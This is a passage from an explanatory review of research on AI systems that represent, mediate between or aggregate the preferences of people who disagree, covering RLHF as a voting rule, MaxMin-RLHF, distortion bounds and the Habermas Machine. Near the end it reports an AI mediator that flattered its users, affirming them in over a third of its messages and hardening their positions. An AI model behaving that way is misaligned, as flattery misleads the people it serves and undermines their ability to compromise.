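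The experimenters told every player in the trading game what each chip was worth, but a real representative has to work out what a particular person thinks. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained language models to do this using contributions from people in the United Kingdom. Groups of three to five people had written their opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator had drafted a statement for the group. Each person then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

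The digital representative replaced a person only in criticizing the draft. It used the question, the person's opinion and the draft to write the criticism that person might have given. Jarrett and colleagues used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to make the models more likely to produce the real criticisms. They trained the models on data from 1,828 people and tested them on data from 462 others, with different questions.

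In one example, a person supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. A trained model with 1 billion parameters wrote only that it agreed with the draft, while one with 30 billion parameters agreed but repeated the worry.

The researchers judged a representative mainly by whether the group's final statement was worth as much to the participants as it would have been if they had given their own criticisms. They estimated this value with a model that predicts how much each person would agree with a statement. Untrained representatives clearly lowered the predicted agreement, while trained ones lowered it little or not at all.

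But this test can miss poor representation. A second language model compared the final statements with statements based on people's real criticisms. When a representative replaced only one person, even the small untrained model did nearly as well as the trained ones, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. If a mediator ignores someone completely, any representative of that person passes the test, even one that writes nonsense. The people represented did not judge the criticisms or the final statements, and Jarrett and colleagues recommend the method for simulations, not for replacing people in real decisions.

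### A neutral facilitator

Another way to reduce delay and breakdown is to add a facilitator that represents none of the parties and helps them talk. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed GUIDE, a facilitator that learns from experience by building a list of written rules about when to speak and what to say, without changing the language model.

The researchers began with 432 conversations in which groups of three real people worked with a facilitator that followed instructions the researchers had written for each task. One part of GUIDE reads these conversations and the participants' ratings and draws lessons from them. Another part adds, changes or removes rules. A language model then compares the new rules with the previous ones by judging what the facilitator would do at selected points in a conversation. It also decides which rules helped or did harm,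 and the process repeats.

The final version had 53 rules. Many require the facilitator to stay silent, for example while people are exchanging messages quickly. At 736 points in conversations that GUIDE had not learned from, the judging model preferred its choices to the original facilitator's 61.4 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

Liu and colleagues then tested it with 154 new groups of three. One task was a negotiation over money. A and B could share $9 if they left out C, A and C could share $7, B and C could share $5, and all three together could share $10. No division of the $10 is stable. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B would need at least $9 between them, A and C $7, and B and C $5. These amounts add up to $21, which counts each member's share twice, so the three would need at least $10.50.

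| Measure | Original facilitator | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed who would share the money | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Agreed on a valid division of it | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Agreed on a charity, in another task | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Friction and anger, from 1 to 5, all tasks | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Words from the facilitator per conversation | 202.7 | 143.8 |

Groups with the GUIDE facilitator reported less friction, and that facilitator said less. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in agreement and conclude that the task results stayed the same. But the data are consistent with both no fall in the rate of valid divisions and a fall of up to about 17 percentage points. A real fall might be explained by the learned rules, which had dropped a reminder that shares must be whole dollars. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the two facilitators. They were recruited at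 different times, and the second set expected less of AI facilitators from the start.

Neither part of the study included groups without a facilitator, so the results can't show whether a facilitator helps. Agreement is also a poor measure of fairness in this game, because a deal between A and B counts as a success even though C gets nothing.

### Negotiation and explicit voting

The representatives could vote instead of bargaining. Suppose the ballot has four packages, in which each of the two issues goes entirely to Ana or entirely to Ben. Under the Borda count, the trade wins with four points, two from each representative. Giving everything to one person gets three points, and the reverse of the trade gets two. The vote involves no delay or risk of breakdown. But with ten such issues, the ballot would need 1,024 packages, whereas negotiators can look for good deals without ranking all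 of them.

Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, argue for voting in systems that recommend things such as travel destinations. A language model represents each interested party, such as travellers, hotels or local residents, and proposes a ranked list. A known voting rule then combines the lists, so anyone can check how much each party influenced the result. In a free discussion between language models, by contrast, the model that speaks first or argues most fluently may dominate. Forster and colleagues have not yet tested the proposed design.

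Uchoa and colleagues (2026) found that mediation by a language model can favour marginalised groups, while numerical aggregation tends to maximise total utility. But they took the preferences from descriptions of invented people and tested only one aggregation rule. A different rule, such as maximising the minimum return, might also have favoured the worst-off. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) combined several rounds of negotiation with voting in a tourism system. The choice of voting rule strongly affected how stable the results were and how often the models hallucinated.

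Designers who replace the vote with a language model still need to choose a rule for combining preferences. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) compared language models' recommendations for groups with those of several explicit rules and found that different models resembled different rules. Gemma 3's recommendations were closest to those of a rule that favours whatever gives any single member the most pleasure. A group that asks a language model for a compromise may therefore get a recommendation based on a rule that nobody chose.

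Users can choose the rule for combining their preferences or delegate that choice. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested three language models on cases where different rules led to different recommendations. Whether a model committed to a recommendation depended strongly on whether the users had kept the choice of rule or delegated it. In a household, the owners could choose a voting rule in advance, let their representatives negotiate, and hold the vote only if the representatives don't agree.

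### Preferences that the simulation takes for granted

Most of these simulations assume that every user's preferences are fixed and exactly known when the results are scored. Renting considers this unrealistic, because people's preferences are hard to put into a formula and may change during a long negotiation. Suppose Ana's representative estimates that dinner has a weight of 0.8 for her, but the true weight is 0.4. The trade is then worth 0.4 to her, less than the 0.5 she would get without a deal. A simulation that scored the trade using the representative's estimate would still record a gain of 0.3.

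Real users would also differ in how well they instruct their representatives. Qian and colleagues describe a study by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for AI agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than in negotiations between people, so giving everyone the same model does not give everyone equal bargaining power. Before a representative accepts a deal, it could tell its user what they would gain and give up, and ask for approval. This would let Ana correct the mistake about her weights if she reads the proposal carefully. Simulated users cannot show how often real people would read that carefully.

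## Training experiments on feedback from people who disagree

In the negotiation simulations, the programs usually received their users' preferences as exact numbers. Developers of language models usually have only comparisons between answers, which they collect from many people. When they fit one reward model to these pooled comparisons, the fitting method determines whose preferences prevail.

### One reward model as a voting rule

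Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With unlimited and evenly spread comparisons, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds even when raters differ in ways the data do not record, such as their incomes or values. This is because the best-fitting scores make each answer's average predicted win rate equal its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

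Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, and the other 40 per cent rank B first, C second and A third. Everyone always chooses the answer they rank higher.

| Answer | Share of comparisons won | Borda points per rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | **1.4** | **1.55** |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.4 | 0 |

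The majority's favourite loses, as it did with the five housemates, who were split in the same way. With these scores, the reward model predicts that only 42 per cent of raters prefer A to B, but 60 per cent do.

The result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developers had compared only A and B, A would have won. A would also get the highest score if they compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either one with C. So developers can change the winner by choosing which answers to compare and how often, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

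Later work has qualified the Borda result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. It also cites a 2026 proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make RLHF follow majorities.

### When the Borda winner is a good compromise

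Whether B is a good choice depends on how strongly the raters prefer some options to others. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B then has an average value of 0.94, compared with 0.6 for A. B is a reasonable compromise here because choosing it over A costs the majority 0.1 and gains the minority 1.

Now suppose the majority values B at only 0.1, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. A's average is 0.92 and B's is 0.46, so choosing B halves the average value. The comparisons are the same in both cases. Someone who believes majorities should decide would object to B in either case.

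With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote and can fail a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money. But giving extreme preferences less weight is useful if the people who hold them want something dangerous.

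They used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, to test the effect of hidden differences. Raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. The researchers then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Correctly predicted which answer raters found more helpful |
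|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpful half only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmless half only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional and cautious, both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one score. The cautious version uses the bottom of that range, so it gives low scores to answers that look good by one standard and terrible by another. It halved the rate of harmful preferences but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. However, the disagreement in this dataset came from two sets of instructions, and the researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

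### Losses that follow other voting rules

Developers can also change the loss, the formula that penalises wrong predictions during training. *Differential Voting*, published in January 2026, proposes losses that imitate two other voting rules. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. In the 60/40 example, the order A, B, C contradicts 40 per cent of the comparisons between A and B, while the order B, A, C contradicts 60 per cent. Both orders contradict 40 per cent of the comparisons between A and C, so the Kemeny rule puts A first. The Copeland rule counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins, and A wins both of its contests.

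Let Δ be the score of the answer a rater preferred minus the score of the other answer. The standard loss and the Kemeny version are:

Bradley–Terry loss: ln(1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

Soft Kemeny loss: 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ))

Here τ sets how gradually the loss changes. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing as the model scores the rejected option further above the preferred one, but the Soft Kemeny loss never exceeds 1. When τ is very small, the Soft Kemeny loss is 1 if the model contradicts a comparison and 0 if it agrees, so training minimises the number of comparisons the model contradicts.

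The Copeland version has a weaker justification. The paper proves that counting wins among the fitted scores gives a Copeland count, but this is true of any set of scores. Training with the Soft Copeland loss at its sharpest setting also minimises the number of comparisons that the scores contradict, so it follows the Kemeny rule. The two rules pick the same winner whenever one answer beats all the others head to head.

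The experiments used invented preferences over five, seven or nine options, with no human raters or language model, and fitted one score per option. When the simulated population mixed several kinds of preference, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to select the option that beat all others head to head, while Soft Kemeny always selected it. Soft Copeland was less reliable when options were nearly tied.

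Training a real reward model this way may be harder. The Soft Kemeny loss is almost flat when the model is confidently wrong, so training has little effect on its worst mistakes. An and Du (2026) warn in their review of such methods, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that properties a designer encourages only through the loss may fail without any visible sign. A developer would therefore have to test which rule the trained model follows.

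### Disagreements that no score can represent

Some patterns of disagreement don't fit any set of scores. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. To match these rates, A's score would have to be about 0.69 above B's, B's 0.69 above C's, and C's 0.69 above A's. This is impossible because A's score would then be about 2.08 higher than itself.

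A reward model calculates its score from an internal representation of the answer, a list of numbers. Dong and colleagues show that this representation affects how much of such a cycle the model can detect. If the representation treats A and C as the same answer, the cycle disappears, but the model also loses the information that most raters prefer C to A. The researchers divide the model's avoidable prediction error into embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no set of scores can match. A richer representation reduces the embedding loss but tends to increase the agreement cost.

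The experiments measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on people's ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), rankings of sushi, and judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench), using two existing programs that turn text into lists of numbers. As the representations became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

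If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a simpler one makes, as the theorem assumes, a reward model using it can always reproduce the simpler version's scores, so its best possible total error cannot be higher. The minimum at an intermediate level must therefore have another cause, such as limited data or imperfect fitting, and does not mean that a simpler representation gives a better reward model. The experiments do show that a more detailed reward model can reveal more disagreement without resolving it.

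### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the single reward model with one for each group of raters and trained the language model to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups. To find the groups, they alternated between assigning each rater to the reward model that best explained that rater's choices and refitting each model to the raters assigned to it. During reinforcement learning, they repeatedly identified the group with the lowest expected reward and updated the language model to raise it.

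*MPO* (2025) relates maximising the minimum reward across groups to maximising a weighted sum of their rewards. For any policy, the weighted sum is smallest when all the weight is on the worst-off group, so maximising the minimum means maximising the sum under the least favourable weights for each policy. The paper finds that both approaches have practical limitations, so it offers a method for mixing preferences after training.

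In their first test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A program generated the preferences of a majority of 80 per cent who wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20 per cent who wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but too long, while MaxMin made them both positive and short.

The second test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. Each of three datasets combined two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 also judged the trained model's answers to 50 prompts against the original model's. The win rates below are averages over the three datasets, while the accuracy figures come from one of them.

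| Training method and ratio of groups | Reward accuracy, group 1 | Reward accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

When group 1 was ten times as large as group 2, the single reward model predicted group 2's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Compared with that case, MaxMin raised group 2's win rate by 12 points without lowering group 1's. But the MaxMin training data seem to have been split equally between the groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that row, MaxMin's advantage was only about four points for group 2 and one for group 1. MaxMin did better for both groups in all three datasets, but 50 prompts are too few to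 establish such small differences.

Like other objectives that use the minimum, this one needs the groups' rewards to be on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. A designer could measure each group's gain over the original model, but the gains would still be in different units. The objective also ignores group size, so a group with 1 per cent of the users can determine the policy if it has the lowest reward.

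### Separate reward models with real raters

If different groups can receive different answers, a developer can train a separate language model for each group, using that group's reward model. In the earlier simulation with 60 programmed raters, separate reward models raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The gain was much smaller in a small experiment with real raters.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the comparisons of 21 raters to learn a list of 16 numbers describing each rater's preferences. They used these lists to divide the raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each group.

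One reward model for all 21 raters predicted 52.1 per cent of the held-out choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent. All three did little better than chance. The paper doesn't report how well the shared model did on each group, so some of the difference may come from one group being easier to predict. Shashidhar and colleagues call their work preliminary. Reward models this weak cannot show whether real raters fall into useful groups.

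A separate reward model for every person would go further, but Shashidhar and colleagues consider this impractical. It would also require many comparisons from each person, and developers may have only one per person.

### Welfare lost by learning from comparisons

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much welfare is lost when a developer has users' comparisons instead of their values. They call a single reward model's target a "mythical user", whose preferences best explain everyone's choices but may not match any real user's. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy achieves half the highest possible average value.

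In their model, each user assigns every answer a value u between 0 and 1 and chooses answer A over answer B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With β = 5, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time.

Suppose one user in ten values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and almost always chooses A. The other nine value B at 0.044 and A at 0, and choose B about 55 per cent of the time. The pooled comparisons then split evenly, although A's average value is 0.1 and B's is about 0.04. They would also split evenly if the values of A and B were swapped, so they can't show which answer is better. Choosing by coin toss would give a distortion (the best average value divided by the average value achieved) of about 1.4. The worst case is higher when there are more answers.

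Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

in some cases. This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. No method can therefore guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best average value when β = 5.

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. For large β, the worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the language model close to its starting point, as it normally does. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

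These limits describe the worst possible populations, so they don't measure how much welfare current chatbots lose. Nash learning also isn't always better than ordinary RLHF. In the 60/40 example, it would always give A, because A beats both other answers. When the majority values B at 0.9, the average value is 0.6 under Nash learning and 0.94 under ordinary RLHF, which chooses B.

More data from each user would help, because repeated comparisons show how strongly people feel, although they also give people a reason to exaggerate. With repeated comparisons, developers can also group similar raters, as MaxMin-RLHF does. A single comparison isn't enough to place someone in a group unless the developer knows something else about them.

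### Personal answers and shared actions

Chatbots with user accounts often have other information about a user, such as settings, instructions and past conversations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) uses this information to give different groups different answers. The developer defines the groups in advance, and one user may belong to several. The algorithm keeps a lottery over answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of that user's groups, asks the user for one comparison, and updates those lotteries.

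With enough data, every group's distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group, stays within the limit from Gölz and colleagues. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. But if group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the worst case is no better than before. The error also depends on how many comparisons come from each group, so more data must be collected when a group is small. A group with 1 per cent of the users supplies only one in every hundred comparisons.

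Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison for training and used other people's ratings to measure the result. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the group got about 93 per cent of the value of its best single lottery instead of 78 per cent. Distortion also fell in every group in a second test, where a language model had rated six answers to one question. The coffee ratings reflect real tastes, but the experiment did not test whether users of a chatbot would prefer its personalised answers.

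Personalising can do better than the best policy that treats everyone alike. Suppose half the users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any policy that gives every user the same chance of receiving A has an average value of 0.5, while giving each user their favourite has an average value of 1. No user has to give anything up, because one person's answer doesn't change what another receives.

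This is often true in private chats, where a chatbot can give Ana a short explanation and Ben a long one. But their robot cooks one dinner for both of them. Even with a perfect reward model for each person, it would need a welfare function, a vote or a negotiation to choose the dinner time.

A private answer can still affect someone else. If Ana asks the chatbot to write a message that pressures Ben into giving up his share of the robot's time, a model trained only on her preferences would help her. A developer can safely personalise the length and style of answers, but needs a rule that considers other people when a request affects them.

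## Experiments in which an AI helps people reach agreement

When a decision affects several people, a program can help them look for an answer they all accept. Researchers at DeepMind have studied this mainly with political questions, using a language model to draft a statement on behalf of a group.

### From separate opinions to one statement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built the first version in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom questions such as whether to lower the speed limit, and each person wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the opinions and drafted 16 statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined these predictions into a score for each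 draft. The group rated the draft with the highest score.

This reward model takes a person's written opinion as an input, unlike the single reward model in ordinary RLHF, so it can score the same draft differently for each person, including people who did not contribute to its training. The training and tests involved 3,211 people in 746 groups.

The welfare functions were the *p*-means described earlier. Suppose the model predicts that five people will rate one draft 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 on a seven-point scale, and that all five will rate another draft 5. The first draft has the higher average (6 against 5), but the second has the higher minimum (5 against 2). Bakker and colleagues compared the average, the product and the minimum, and found that the choice of function made no reliable difference to a group's average or lowest rating. The drafts with the best average also did well with the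 strongest dissenters, so the average and the minimum may seldom have conflicted this sharply among the 16 drafts.

In more than 70 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the chosen statements to those from a version of Chinchilla that had been given only instructions or examples. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning the model on highly rated statements, while choosing among 16 drafts added less. People also preferred the best statement to the best opinion by another group member 65 per cent of the time, but this was an easy test because the opinion writers were not trying to write a compromise.

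The researchers also withheld some participants' opinions from the model without telling them. These participants agreed with the model's statement about half a point less than those whose opinions it had read, although both groups rated the statement's quality about the same. The model was therefore responding to the opinions it had read and not just writing statements that anyone would like.

About half the time, the members of a group disagreed about the original proposal. In 41 per cent of these cases, the model wrote at least one statement that everyone agreed with. But people can agree on a statement and still disagree about what to do. In one example, picked at random by the researchers, one person wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and deaths, another wanted lower limits only in built-up areas, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement called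 the current limits appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of speeding. It mentioned the first person's concern about pollution but rejected the lower limits that person wanted.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a revised design with 5,734 people. The design, the Habermas Machine, is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

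The new design replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. The reward model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner by comparing drafts in pairs. Under this rule, very similar drafts cannot split the vote. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) defends the change by citing two problems with welfare functions described earlier: the lack of a common scale and the incentive to exaggerate.

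But in the example with five people, four prefer the first draft, so it now wins however much the fifth dislikes it. The fifth person can object in the next stage. The model runs its simulated election several times, and the group members rank the winning drafts. Each member privately criticises the top-ranked draft, and the model uses these criticisms to write new drafts. The group ranks those too, and each person then chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

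| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's statement against a human mediator's | 439 | 56% preferred the AI's |
| Revised statement against the first one | 1,692 | 64–68% preferred the revised one |
| Revision that used the criticisms against one that did not | 245 | Groups ranked the first kind higher |
| Agreement within groups before and after AI mediation | 1,692 | Rose by about 8 points |
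| The same, but people only read and rated each other's opinions | 372 | No change |

People might prefer a revised statement just because they have put more work into it. The third test controlled for this by having everyone write criticisms, so the effort was the same for both kinds of revision.

The comparison with human mediators is less impressive than it sounds. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the chance of a bonus, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. Their statements were also shorter, averaging 105 words against the AI's 126, although people still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their judgments did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the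 minority's view. The article's opening summary nevertheless lists perceived fairness among the AI's advantages.

### Changes of mind and minority views

The researchers measured agreement within a group as the difference between the percentages for and against a proposal. A group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4 to 1 scores 60. An average rise of eight points therefore equals one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When asked directly, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and had not changed in 60 per cent.

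Reading other people's opinions had no such effect, so the change did not come merely from learning what others thought. But the people in that control group could not talk to each other either, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI works better than a conversation. Views seemed to converge similarly in groups that preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's, so the quality of the shared statement may matter more than who writes it.

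To see whether the statements neglected minorities, the researchers used a program that converts text into numbers and placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each statement's position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The increase is consistent with the model taking into account minority members' criticisms of the first draft. The weights are approximate, since an opinion's position on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in people's own ratings of the proposal.

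People's views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority can therefore have more than its share of influence on the text and still lose supporters. The researchers found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements supporting its view.

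Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people representative of the UK population, in three weekly sessions covering nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five questions opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. These results support the earlier ones, but they come from the same team. Every group used the AI mediator, so some of the shift might have happened if people had just spent an hour thinking about the questions.

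### Criticism since 2025

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections to the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason with one another, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also argue that such tools treat political problems as technical ones.

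Tessler and colleagues had partly answered the first objection in 2024. They wrote that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't agree with all of it. Describing a disagreement fairly is a reasonable aim for a public debate, but it is less useful for a robot that has to act. For example, Ana and Ben might both approve a statement that dinner should be early and calls should be quiet, but that statement doesn't specify when the robot should cook.

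Other criticisms concern who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If those people stay away, even a fair mediator will produce statements for an unrepresentative group. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that those who do join still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives do this for them, which raises the problems described earlier.

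Tessler and colleagues themselves raise further problems in their 2026 paper. The election gives everyone an equal vote, but each vote is the reward model's prediction, which may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The system also does nothing to ensure that its drafts cover the range of opinions in the group. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

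All the experiments used groups of about five. Newer language models can process thousands of opinions at once, but people could hardly check whether the resulting statement was accurate, and a statement that offends none of them might have little substance. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 groups of ten, and each group would agree on a statement. The AI would then look for agreement among ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten larger groups that result.

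This makes the process easier to check but could distort the result. If each stage followed its majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six groups, which is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine gives minorities some weight, so the distortion would probably be smaller, but fairness at each table still wouldn't guarantee a fair final statement.

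### Preparing people before they negotiate

AI can also prepare people for a direct conversation. Professional mediators often meet each party privately first to discuss what that party wants and where it could compromise. In a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, 34 per cent skipped these substantive discussions in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a program to provide this missing preparation.

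The program consists of four modules, all based on the language model GPT-4o. One predicts the user's priorities and attitudes from the conversation, a second talks to the user, and a third reviews each message before the user sees it. The fourth writes a report for a human mediator. Each conversation involves only one party, and the program has no information about what the others want. It can therefore prepare all the parties at the same time, but it cannot look for trades between them.

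In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to the program for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about 0.65 points on a five-point scale in both groups, and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by 0.7 to 0.8 points. The study was too small to rule out a considerable difference between the program and the professionals. The program had instructions not to mention that it was an AI unless asked, which may have affected trust.

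The program predicted users' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the mediators. Better predictions would help an agent that has to represent a user, but these predictions came from a single scenario with three familiar issues.

The program also agreed with its users too readily. It included affirming remarks in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. People who had talked to the program then rated the three issues slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. If Ana's adviser keeps telling her that her wishes are reasonable, she may find it harder to give up dinner at six.

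Bergen and Kraus changed the instructions so that the program questioned vague answers, asked how the roommates might see things, and discussed what to do if the negotiation failed. They also made the reviewing module stricter. In a second study with 22 students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. The students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly, but their trust rose less than before, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. The two studies were separate, so differences between the students may explain part of the change.

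The students answered the questions immediately after the conversation, and no negotiation followed, so the studies cannot show whether the preparation leads to better agreements or whether less flattery makes people more willing to compromise.

### A redistribution rule designed to win votes

The systems described so far help people write or talk, but leave the decision to them. In Democratic AI, reinforcement learning designs the rule that decides what each person gets. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), using an investment game for four players. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three received equal amounts of between two and ten coins each. Everyone privately decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players.

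Suppose the rich player has ten coins and invests five, while three poor players have two each and invest both. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The table compares three standard rules. The last column shows what the rich player would have had by investing nothing.

| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with | Rich player, if investing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
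| Equally | 9.4 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| By coins invested | 13.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| By share of own coins invested | 7.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Equal division rewards people who leave the investing to others. Dividing by coins invested encourages everyone to invest but preserves the inequality. The third rule helps the poor players, but the rich player loses by investing and may stop, which shrinks the fund for everyone. A popular rule has to avoid all three problems.

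Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the rule on new people, added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted for the one they wanted to use again.

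| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Division by coins invested | 60.8% |
| Division by share of own coins invested | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their own return | 57.2% |
| Human referees with about an hour's training, paid £2 per vote | 63.3% |

The AI's rule resembled the third standard rule, but gave almost nothing to players who invested less than about half their coins. When inequality was greatest, it did no better than that standard rule, with 47.4 per cent of the votes.

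The votes are good evidence of what players wanted, because the players had experienced both rules and played for real money. They also had no reason to vote strategically, since the chance of playing again under a rule equalled its share of the four votes, as in random dictatorship.

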